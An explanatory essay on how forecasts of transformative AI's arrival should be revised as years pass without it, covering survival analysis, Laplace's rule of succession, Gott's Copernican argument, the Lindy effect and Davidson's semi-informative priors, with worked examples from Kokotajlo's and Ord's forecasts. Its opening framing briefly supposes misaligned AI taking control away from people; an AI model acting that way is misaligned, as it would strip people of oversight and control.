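# How catastrophe forecasts should move as years pass without transformative AI

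## What is forecast, and what a year without arrival changes

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change civilisation, as farming and the steam engine did. Most researchers who fear an AI catastrophe, such as AI systems taking control away from people, expect the danger to come with AI of this kind. Their forecasts of catastrophe therefore combine a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive with an estimate of how likely catastrophe is if it does. The arrival forecast should change as years pass without transformative AI. Someone who in 2020 gave even odds of arrival by 2030 cannot still give even odds in December 2030, with no arrival so far, unless they have a new reason. Their forecasts for 2031 and 2050 should change too. Once it is clear what was being forecast, working out the size and direction of these changes is mostly elementary probability.

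### What counts as arrival

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists this definition with three others and finds all four somewhat ambiguous, since it is unclear what AI would have to do for the comparison to hold. More specific definitions differ in how much they require. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, used AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) set a much higher bar, requiring AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a looser term for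 AI with roughly a person's breadth of ability.) The estimate of under 1% applies to that higher bar. The paper also calls such AI "rather likely by 2100" and expects important steps towards it before 2043.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, chose a threshold to suit the forecast's purpose. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, he sets it where AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its aims differed from people's), or has left half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global pace of technological progress. He chose that region because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be heavily disrupted, so people want their work to have its effect before then.

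One commenter on *Broad Timelines* objected that these milestones differ from one another and that people would argue for years over whether AI could take over. Ord granted the vagueness but saw no precise test that would serve the same purpose. If the threshold is something measurable, such as AI being able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, the forecast depends on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep for reasons of legal responsibility. Forecasters would also still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. Ord's answer seems right for planning, but vague milestones make it harder to learn from the passing years, because that requires knowing whether a given year passed without transformative AI.

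The same forecaster can give different dates for different thresholds of AI capability. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the small research nonprofit AI Futures Project, put his median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at December 2030, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The median is the date by which he thought such AI was as likely as not to have arrived. His median for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would lay off all its human software engineers before giving it up, was then about a year earlier, in late 2029, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

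Some people think AGI has already arrived. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in Nature in February 2026, concluded that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines exist, a phrase quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, his third such declaration by Roytburg's count (2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

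No definition or test of AGI is generally accepted, and neither Brockman nor Huang named one, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). In March, Huang had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he left that definition out of the September announcement. The critics do have tests. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, uses a Google DeepMind scale to rate current systems as "emerging" but short of "competent" AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that researchers disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that it came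 with the first large language models, while Joscha Bach, who helped to start the field, thinks that a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power than today's.

Whether transformative AI has arrived therefore depends on the threshold used and the date of the judgement. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, it arrived some time before 2026. By Ord's, it seems not to have arrived in 2026, however much AI progressed that year. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July, he still thought it was likely to be a decade away. On 27 November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, were still debating the probability that AI more competent than any human expert will arrive before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Kokotajlo's figure as above 50% and Erdil's as about 20%. Halperin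 would look for an outward sign in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about a point to real rates, so the growth that AI executives talk of would mean real rates near 10%. Roytburg reports a rise of three to four points since 2021, which is large but well short of that.

A year without transformative AI is useful evidence only if the threshold for arrival stays fixed. Musser recounts that the field used to redraw the line between human and machine after each advance to keep the two apart, and that AI companies now try to erase it. A forecaster who keeps redrawing the line will conclude every year that transformative AI hasn't arrived, whatever happens, and so can learn nothing from those years. If the forecaster erases the line instead, the forecast will come true without any change in the world.

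The forecast's conditions matter in the same way. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states this condition explicitly because earlier versions had left it unclear. If governments slowed AI down and 2029 ended without arrival, that year would be little or no evidence against the forecast, because the forecast assumes no such slowdown.

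### Survival, hazard and the cumulative forecast

Once the threshold is fixed, arrival is a single event at an unknown time, so we can study it with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with lifetimes. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), a paper on how long things last, sets out the two relevant functions.

The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that arrival has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The cumulative forecast, 1 − S(t), is the chance that arrival has happened by t. A statement such as "50% by 2038" is a point on the cumulative forecast.

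The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance of arrival in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet, expressed per unit of time. In a short step dt, a share h(t)dt of the remaining survival probability drains away, so S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)dt). Multiplying all the steps from the start up to t gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

or, in words, survival decays exponentially in the area under the hazard curve so far. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 a year for five years. The area is 0.5, S is about 0.61, and the cumulative forecast is 39%. If the hazard rate doubles for the last two of those years, the area is 0.7 and the cumulative forecast reaches 50%.

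If the hazard rate is a constant k, then S(t) = exp(−kt) and the wait is memoryless, meaning that the distribution of the remaining time does not depend on how much time has already passed. The wait for a radioactive atom to decay is an example.

Now let some time pass, up to a date s, without arrival. Every date before s has become impossible. The forecaster deletes the probability that lay on those dates and scales up the rest until it adds to 1 again. The rest amounts to S(s), so scaling up means dividing by S(s). For any later deadline D,

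chance of arrival by D, given none by s = 1 − S(D)/S(s)

Rescaling doesn't change the relative odds of the remaining years or the hazard rate at any later date, because the hazard rate is already conditional on no arrival up to that date. So a complete forecast made in 2026 already implies the revised forecast for 2029 if nothing has happened by then.

### A worked case

In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Ord's breakdown of that forecast by US presidential term, published by Forethought, the probability is 28% for the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later.

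If the current term ends without arrival, its 28 of the 100 percentage points drop out and 72 remain. The chance of arrival in the second term is then 35/72, or 49%, and the chance of arrival by January 2037, when the third term ends, is (35 + 13)/72, or 67%. If the second term also passes without arrival, 37 points remain, and the chance of arrival in the third term, and so by January 2037, is 13/37, or 35%.

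| Standpoint, with no arrival so far | Chance for the current or next term | Chance by January 2037 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 28% | 76% | December 2030 |
| January 2029 | 49% | 67% | early 2033 |
| January 2033 | 35% | 35% | after January 2037 |

The medians in the lower rows come from the same deletion. In January 2029, 72 points remain. Half of that is 36, so the new median is the date when the old cumulative forecast reaches 28 + 36 = 64%. The first two terms account for 63%, so that date is just after January 2033.

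Between the first row and the second, the chance of arrival in the coming term rises while the chance of arrival by 2037 falls. The January 2037 deadline is fixed, so each year that passes leaves one year less for arrival. In the formula, S(D) stays the same while S(s) shrinks, so the ratio rises and the chance falls. If the only new evidence is that time has passed without arrival, the chance of arrival by a fixed deadline can never increase. The coming term is a moving window of constant length, so the chance of arrival within it depends only on the hazard rate during that window. Kokotajlo expected the hazard rate to rise and then fall. His figures average roughly 10% a year in the first window, 15% in the second and 10% in the third.

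Part of the jump from 28% to 49% is an artefact, because the current term had only three years left in January 2026. At the same yearly rate, the probability for a full four-year term would have been about 35%. The remaining rise, from 35% to 49%, reflects what Kokotajlo believed about the years around 2030.

These figures date from the start of 2026, and Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates because of evidence other than the passage of time. In September he told a US Senate subcommittee that he would guess "about 50% chance by end of 2028" (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). That estimate is for AI companies automating their own research, which is a different threshold from the one behind the 28%, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

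### Next year, the deadline and the median

When people say timelines are getting longer or shorter, they may mean any of three quantities: the chance of arrival in the next year or so, the chance of arrival by a fixed date, or the number of years until the median arrival date. The table's columns can't be used in place of one another. For example, the median date moves later at each step, while the number of years until that date falls from five to about four and then rises back above four.

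With a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of arrival in the next twelve months is always about 10% and the median is always just under seven years away, but the chance by any fixed date falls with each year that passes without arrival. A forecaster who holds to this rate will say "about seven years" in 2026 and again in 2031, though the repetition may look evasive. This doesn't settle whether the forecaster should still believe in that rate in 2031.

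The most likely single year, the mode, causes even more confusion. Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, because so much of the probability lay in a long tail of later years. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in what was then their most likely year. A later note explains that their medians were somewhat later. Newspapers afterwards compared the old mode with a new median. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained about this comparison and about reports implying that its members had been confident of 2027. Ord remarks that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

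### Broad forecasts and narrow ones

How much a year without transformative AI changes a forecast depends on how much probability the forecast had put on that year, and Ord argues that nobody should put very much on any one year. Well-informed people disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to think it very unlikely that some of the people who disagree see things more clearly, but between equals that happens about half the time. These people also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence. Forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo, a leading voice for short timelines, had an 80% interval running from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to average Kokotajlo's forecast with those of Erdil and Ajeya Cotra. In 2023, all three forecasts were skewed in the same way but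 spread over different lengths of time.

A commenter on *Broad Timelines* who put 50% on the full automation of AI research within five years said that deferring to other experts made the distribution a little wider and the median later, but didn't make much difference. The commenter accepted that distributions should be wide, and mainly argued that most people should still work on short-timeline scenarios because effort has more leverage there.

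Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival in the first five years. If it doesn't arrive in those years, that 20% drops out and the probability of each later date rises by a quarter. The chance of arrival by 2038 then falls from 50% to 30/80, or about 38%, which is a noticeable change but far from a refutation of the forecast.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a narrower forecast in early 2025, writing that AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95% and 2030 ends without such systems, deleting the probability assigned to the elapsed years removes 95 points and multiplies the remaining 5 by twenty. The forecaster's beliefs about the 2030s then depend entirely on how they had distributed those 5 points, which hardly anyone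 thinks about carefully. Most people in that position would stop trusting the model behind the forecast before they rescaled the remaining probability.

Forecasters who reach the tail of their forecast without transformative AI can also be less sure of the date than before. If two terms passed without arrival, 65% of Kokotajlo's remaining probability would fall after January 2037, spread thinly over decades. The AI Futures Project similarly told a reader that its own model's authors may become less confident if a year's data point to later dates, because the uncertainty then spreads over more later years.

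### Deleting years and doubting the model

Deleting the years that have passed from a forecast is arithmetic that requires only a probability distribution over arrival dates and a calendar, so two people who share a distribution must agree on the result. To learn that the model behind the distribution was wrong, a forecaster must also have given some probability to at least one rival model from the beginning.

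Suppose a forecaster has only one model, which gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving each year. Under that model, five years without arrival had a 59% chance, so they are not very surprising. Fifty would be very surprising, but in either case the model's chance for the next year is still 10%. Ruling out the years that have passed cannot lower that figure by itself. Now suppose the forecaster also has a second model with a 2% chance each year, under which five years without arrival had a 90% chance. Those five years are about one and a half times as likely under the second model, so it gains weight and the forecaster's blended chance for the next year falls.

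This can happen without any change in AI. Ord illustrates this with a radioactive substance of unknown half-life. As time passes without a decay, the observer learns that the substance is probably one of the stable kinds, though the substance itself has not changed.

If the published distribution is already a weighted average of rival models, deleting the elapsed years from it does this reweighting automatically, though it accounts only for the passing of time. A common mistake is to delete years from one's favourite model alone and treat the result as one's whole opinion. In the example with two rates, this mistake keeps the forecast at 10% for ever. The correct figure after five years without arrival depends on the slower rate's starting weight. It is about 5% if the two rates started with equal weights, and still above 9% if the slower rate started with one-twentieth of the weight.

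## When the length of the wait is all one knows

A forecaster who is unsure whether the yearly rate is 10% or 2% should lean more towards 2% after a run of years without transformative AI. Someone with no idea of the rate can update in the same way across every possible rate. Suppose they know only how many years people have been trying and failing to build transformative AI. Probability theory gives an exact answer for this case. Hardly anyone knows so little, but the answer isolates the effect of passing time from everything else a forecaster might learn in those years.

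### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a formula for such cases and set it out in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). Statisticians now call it the rule of succession. In a simple example, an urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball n times, putting it back after each draw, and it is white every time. The rule gives the probability that the next ball will be black.

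Let p be the share of black balls, and treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance of n white balls in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 white balls in a row is likewise 1/(n + 2). A run of n therefore continues with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), and

chance that the run ends on the next draw = 1/(n + 2)

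Applied to AI, each year is a draw, and each year without AGI is a white ball. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) counts from 1956, when a summer conference at Dartmouth College founded the field. That made 65 years without AGI by 2021 and a chance of 1/67, or 1.5%, that it would arrive in 2022. At the end of 2026 the count is 70, and the chance for 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4%.

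The same rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, as Epoch AI points out. No one familiar with research would accept those figures. Seventy years without success have since made the rule's estimates much less optimistic, but a forecaster with only a short record would still get estimates that are too high.

### Ada, Byron and the unit of time

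Another fault of the rule is that its answer depends on how time is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. Local architects ask them for the chance of another quiet decade. Ada treats the past decade as one trial, which gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next, so she answers 2/3. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and multiplies the chances of ten more quiet years, 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, to get 11/21, or 52%. Counting in days would give almost exactly 1/2.

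They disagree because they held different beliefs before looking at any record. Ada treats every chance of an earthquake per decade as equally likely, which gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2. Byron treats every chance per year as equally likely, which gives ten quiet years in a row a probability of only 1/11.

The difference matters less once the record covers many units. Counting from 1956, seven decades without transformative AI give an 11.1% chance that it arrives in the next decade if the unit is a decade, 12.3% if the unit is a year and 12.5% if the unit is a day.

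Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on the unit, using an idea of Eric Neyman's. Cut the T years of waiting into N equal pieces and apply Laplace's rule to the pieces. The chance of no event in the next t years is then (N + 1)/(N + 1 + Nt/T). As the pieces get smaller, N grows without limit and the expression settles at

chance of no arrival in the next t years, after T years without it = 1/(1 + t/T)

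They also tried treating the yearly rate of events as unknown, using the only initial weights that give the same answers in any unit of time. This approach fails when the record holds no events, because it puts so much weight on rates near zero that it implies the event will never come. They fix this by adding one imaginary event to the record, which leads back to the formula above.

Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the imaginary event makes low rates artificially unlikely. The formula is therefore a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait, at least until the record is long enough to outweigh the starting assumption. They also warn against using it to forecast much further ahead than the record goes back. After one year of waiting, for example, it gives a 91% chance of arrival in the next ten years, which is absurd in the same way as the Dartmouth example.

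### Gott's argument from an ordinary moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula in a different way. In *A grim reckoning* (1997), he recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he had a 50% chance of seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

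In general, if the moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the total duration, the chance that it falls in the first 1/(1 + Y) of it is 1/(1 + Y). The future is then at least Y times as long as the past. Substituting t/T for Y gives Sevilla and Erdil's formula. Gott usually gave a 95% interval, which runs from 1/39 of the past duration to 39 times it. For a wait of 70 years, that means between 1.8 and 2,730 more years.

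Gott called this an application of the Copernican principle, the assumption that an observer's position is not special. But a forecaster in 2026 knows the date and when the wait began, so it isn't obvious that the principle still helps. The physicist Carlton Caves argued in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that it doesn't. According to Caves, the principle yields Gott's formula for something whose age is unknown, but the formula then predicts nothing. Once the age is known, the forecaster should delete the durations already ruled out and rescale the rest, as with Kokotajlo's presidential terms, so the result depends entirely on the original distribution.

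Gott's formula follows from this deletion only if the original distribution had a hazard rate of 1/T after T years, which is 10% a year after ten years of waiting, 2% after fifty and 1.4% after seventy. Caves calls this the belief of someone who can identify no time scale for the phenomenon, past or future. Gott (2007) replied in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that he thought only that he didn't know the time scale of such problems, not that they had none. Their disagreement over the derivation leaves open why anyone should expect the hazard rate to fall in this way.

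### How an unknown rate produces a falling one

Ord supplies a reason in his paper on the Lindy effect. The effect has several definitions. In its median form, the median remaining lifetime of a thing always equals its age, and this requires a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, in which the survival probability falls in inverse proportion to time. Something T years old then has a 1/2 chance of lasting to 2T, a 1/3 chance of lasting to 3T and a 1/4 chance of lasting to 4T. This is Gott's formula once more. (Benoît Mandelbrot's version, in which the *average* remaining lifetime equals the age, needs exponent 2, so the two versions can't both hold. With exponent 1 the average is infinite.)

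Under the median form, someone who counts from 1956 and has waited 70 years puts the median arrival another 70 years away, at the end of 2096. If 2027 ends without arrival, the wait is 71 years and the median moves to the end of 2098. Each year without arrival makes the median date two years later.

A thing that hardens with age would show the Lindy effect, and so would a problem that gets harder the longer people work on it. Ord shows that neither is necessary. Suppose the hazard rate is some constant k, so that nothing in the world changes as the years go by. The forecaster doesn't know k and treats every value from 0 up to a maximum K as equally likely. For a given k the survival probability is e^(−kt). The forecaster's own survival probability is the average of these curves:

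S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When Kt is large, the exponential term all but vanishes and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt), a Pareto tail with exponent 1. The hazard rate that goes with the averaged curve, which Ord calls the effective hazard, is

h(t) = 1/t − K/(e^(Kt) − 1)

The effective hazard starts at K/2, the average of the rates, and approaches 1/t as t, the number of years without arrival, grows. With K at 0.2 a year, the hazard is 10% a year at the start, 6.9% after ten years, 4.6% after twenty and 1.4% after seventy, by which time the choice of K hardly matters.

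The fall comes from the same reweighting as with two rates, but it is drastic after a wait of seventy years. A constant rate of 10% a year had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of producing a wait that long, compared with about 1 in 2 for a rate of 1%. The same thing happens in a population whose members have different fixed rates. Those with high rates drop out early, so the average rate among the survivors falls even though no member's rate changes. Transformative AI arrives only once, so there is no such population to observe. The Lindy effect here is what Ord calls epistemic, meaning that it is a feature of the forecaster's estimate. He says that experiments can't really refute this kind of effect, and that it is better to ask which assumptions produce it.

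### Rising hazards

A constant hazard rate is a strange assumption for AI, since the field has far more researchers and computers than it had in 1956. But the effective hazard in Ord's result still declines if the hazard rate grows as a power of time. Let the rate be kt^β, with k again unknown and every value from 0 to K equally likely. For a given k, the survival probability is exp(−kt^(β+1)/(β + 1)). Averaged over k, it falls as 1/t^(β+1) in the long run, so the effective hazard approaches (β + 1)/t, which is higher than the 1/t for a constant rate but still declines.

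If β is 1, the true hazard rate rises in proportion to time, so it was twice as high after 60 years as after 30. Counting from 1956, the chance of arrival in the ten years after 2026 is then 1 − (70/80)², or 23.4%, nearly double the figure for a constant rate. The median at the end of 2026 is 29 years away. If five more years pass without arrival, the chance for the following ten falls to 22.1%. The forecaster can therefore be sure that each year is more dangerous than the last and still lower the estimate for the coming decade, because the evidence that k is small outweighs the known rise.

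The Lindy effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially or faster. Take a hazard rate of ke^(ct), where c is the growth rate. The averaged survival curve then falls as e^(−ct) in the long run, and the effective hazard levels off at c. If the hazard doubles every seven years, c is about 0.1, and the median is always about seven years away. Seven more quiet years halve the plausible values of k, but growth doubles the hazard for any given k over the same period, so the two changes cancel. Ord suggests this may be why human lifespans show no Lindy effect, since the risk of death rises exponentially in old age. A forecaster who ties the chance of transformative AI to something that grows exponentially, as computing power has, should therefore not expect quiet years to lower the chance for the coming decade.

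The effect also fades if the forecaster is certain that the rate exceeds some minimum. If k cannot be below 3% a year, the effective hazard after 70 years is about 3% plus 1/70, or 4.4%, and it never drops below 3% however long the wait. The hazard keeps falling as 1/t only if the forecaster allows for rates arbitrarily close to zero. For AI, that means taking seriously the possibility that arrival is hardly more likely in any given year than it was in the 1950s.

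### The start date

At the end of 2026, the formula needs only the year from which to start counting. Epoch AI describes this as the time before which failure to build AGI is little evidence about the chance of later success. It discusses 1956 and also 1945, which it gives as the date of the first digital computer. One could equally argue for 2012, when a neural network clearly won an image-recognition contest and set off the current wave of deep learning. The argument would be that earlier methods could not have succeeded, so their failure was not evidence.

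| Count from | Years waited by end of 2026 | Chance in next ten years, at end of 2026 | Chance in next ten years, at end of 2031 | Chance by end of 2036, at end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 81 | 11.0% | 10.4% | 5.5% |
| 1956 | 70 | 12.5% | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| 2012 | 14 | 41.7% | 34.5% | 20.8% |

All the figures after the first two columns assume that transformative AI has not arrived by the date given. Five more years without it lower the chance of arrival in the next ten years by less than one percentage point for a forecaster who counts from 1956, and by about seven points for one who counts from 2012. Choosing 2012 instead of 1956 raises today's chance by 29 points. A forecaster who counts from 2012 would have to wait until the end of 2082 to reach the 12.5% that counting from 1956 gives today.

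In every row, the chance of arrival by the end of 2036 roughly halves over the five years, mostly because half the time before that fixed deadline has passed.

The formula doesn't determine the right start date. Counting from antiquity, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, would make the chance for the next decade tiny, but it would also assume that AI was as likely to arrive in a year of the Roman era as in a modern one. Counting from 2012 has the fault that Sevilla and Erdil warn of, because it puts the chance of arrival within ten years at 91% in 2013. The 42% therefore depends mostly on the starting assumption, and the 12.5% depends on it somewhat less.

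The unit used to measure the wait matters as much as the start date. If the forecaster measures it in total research done, and that total doubles every five years, the median is one doubling away, which is five years instead of the 70 years obtained by measuring in calendar time. This is equivalent to the exponentially growing hazard discussed earlier. One version of Gott's argument in the forum thread *Greatest Lower Bound for AGI* also includes exponential growth and puts AGI at around 2030.

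### Plays, presidents and old dogs

Gott tested his formula on things with shorter lifespans than the human race. On 27 May 1993, the day his original paper appeared in *Nature*, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway, and he phoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within his 95% limits. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, again all within the limits. Gott also checked the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. By July 2003, the formula's predictions had proved right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case still open. That is a success rate of 94.55%, assuming nobody governs past the age of 100.

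These results are less impressive than they look, because the top of each interval is 1,521 times the bottom. The musical *Cats* had run for 3,885 days, so its interval ran from 100 more days to 415 more years. Caves remarks that anyone could have written down a range that wide and been right. He thinks a proper test should look at the high probabilities the formula gives to very long futures. In late 1999, for example, the formula gave *Cats* a one in five chance of running for at least another 68.6 years, but the show closed within ten months.

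A baseball forecast is closer to the AI case, since it involves waiting for something to happen. In 1996 Gott predicted with 95% confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who had not won a World Series since 1917, would win one between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005, and Gott counted this as a success. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), a sequel to Caves's first critique, calculates that Gott's formula had given only a 10% chance of a title by then. Assuming that every major-league club had the same chance each year would have given 26%, so the number of clubs competing is more informative than the length of one club's wait.

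Caves also tried to get Gott to bet. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. By Gott's formula, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would die before then. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died without reaching twice their 1999 ages. Gott argued that the formula applies to a dog chosen at random, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition.

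Ord explains how both men have a point. Suppose that in every year of every person's life, someone estimates that the person has as many years left as they have lived. The estimates made in the first half of each life will be too low and those made in the second half too high, so exactly half will be wrong in each direction. The estimate is therefore perfectly calibrated whatever the pattern of human mortality. It is also very inaccurate, giving a two-year-old two more years and an 80-year-old another 80. The median from a life table is just as well calibrated and far more accurate. The two estimates agree only when lifetimes follow the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.

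The same holds for waiting. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, someone who had said every year since 1956 that the wait would last as long again as it already had would have named dates that were too early before 1998 and too late after it. Their forecasts would have been calibrated over the whole 84 years, but that would not help someone planning in 2026 to tell which half of the wait they are in.

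### Knowing more than the length of the wait

Laplace recognized that his rule suits only people who know nothing beyond the record of past events. Assuming that recorded history went back 5,000 years, he used the rule to put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. He then added that the odds were "incomparably greater" for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

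Gott accepted this too. He wouldn't use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see its beginning, and he grants that data on similar cases usually give a tighter forecast. His example is Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days in May 1993. From that alone, Gott predicted that Clinton would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. The record of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms, the dates of elections and the risks of death and resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton stayed for another 2,795 days, which fell within all three ranges.

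People who forecast AI are closer to that last position than to the first. They know roughly how much money and computing power go into the field, what current systems can do, and how long other technologies took. Caves concludes that Gott's formula is the best choice only when one can't identify any time scales, and that current information about how something is going usually beats any prior estimate of its lifetime. For example, a show's ticket sales predict when it will close better than its age does.

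A commenter on *Greatest Lower Bound for AGI* objected more bluntly that the argument "proves too much". It gives about the same answer for any future event that would end a wait begun in the last century. If people began waiting for commercial fusion power, a cure for ageing and transformative AI in the same year, the formula would give all three the same chance of arriving in the next decade, even if one were visibly close.

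This objection applies more to the level of the forecast than to the direction in which it changes. Someone with better evidence about the rate will start from a different figure and will usually change it less after a year without transformative AI. Ord gives the example of mortality, where one neighbour's survival adds almost nothing to what a person has already learned from a life table built from millions of deaths. No comparable data exist for AI, so the length of the wait is still some evidence about the rate. If the rate is constant but unknown, and the wait is counted from 1956, each further year without arrival lowers the yearly chance of arrival by about one seventieth of its value.

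## Adding what is known about how technologies arrive

Laplace's rule gave the people at Dartmouth an even chance of building AGI in their first year because it leaves out everything people know about research, including that ambitious projects usually take decades. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built some of that knowledge into the rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956. Each year this person hears how many researchers and how much computing power have gone into AI, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what odds of AGI this person should give in 2021. By AGI he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

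### The update rule

The method needs four inputs: a start date for counting failures, a definition of a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which sets how fast failures lower the estimate. A first version treats each calendar year as a trial and starts the count in 1956.

The odd name comes from a way of reading Laplace's rule. After n failures the rule gives 1/(n + 2), which is the share of successes someone would count if they had already seen one success and one failure before the record began. Davidson lets both of these imaginary numbers vary. With v virtual successes and w virtual failures, the first-trial probability is v/(v + w), and

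chance of success on the next trial, after n failures = v/(v + w + n)

Writing the first-trial probability as 1/m turns this into 1/(m + n/v).

As in Laplace's urn, every trial has the same unknown chance of success. For his initial beliefs about that chance, Davidson uses a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes Laplace's flat one. The number of trials up to the first success then follows what statisticians call a beta-geometric distribution. With one virtual success it is simple:

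chance of no success in the first n trials = (m − 1)/(m − 1 + n)

A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore amounts to even odds, at the outset, that AGI takes more than 299 years.

The number of virtual successes determines how firmly the forecaster holds the first estimate. If that estimate is 1/100 a year and fifty years pass without success, it drops to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, to 1/150 with one, and to only 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 much too large, because fifty failures in a row are unsurprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. He thinks that with ten virtual successes the estimate responds too little to failure. At a yearly chance of 1/100, a hundred failures in a row have only about a 37% chance of happening, yet they would lower the estimate only to 1/110. He prefers a number between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1. As the number grows without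 limit, the forecaster becomes certain of the rate and stops learning from failure, like the forecaster with a single model who says 10% a year however many years pass.

### Looking for comparable projects

The first-trial probability affects the answer more than any other input. Davidson drew it from four reference classes, or groups of comparable cases.

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to develop. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. An optimist could give AGI a 50% chance within fifty years of the field's founding, which implies a first-trial probability of about 1/50. Because the list contains only successes, Davidson's more cautious estimate is 25% within a hundred years, which implies a first-trial probability of 1/300. He would not go below 1/3,000, which gives only a 3% chance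 in a century.

Technologies that transformed work and society are a stricter comparison. Davidson counts two such transformations in about 10,000 years, the farming and industrial revolutions. Technology advances much faster now than it did for most of that time, so he assumes that the chance of another transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. In his summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he puts the chance for a year such as 1957 at between 1/130 and 1/40. AGI is only one of the transformations that could happen, so he treats such figures as upper limits on the chance of AGI.

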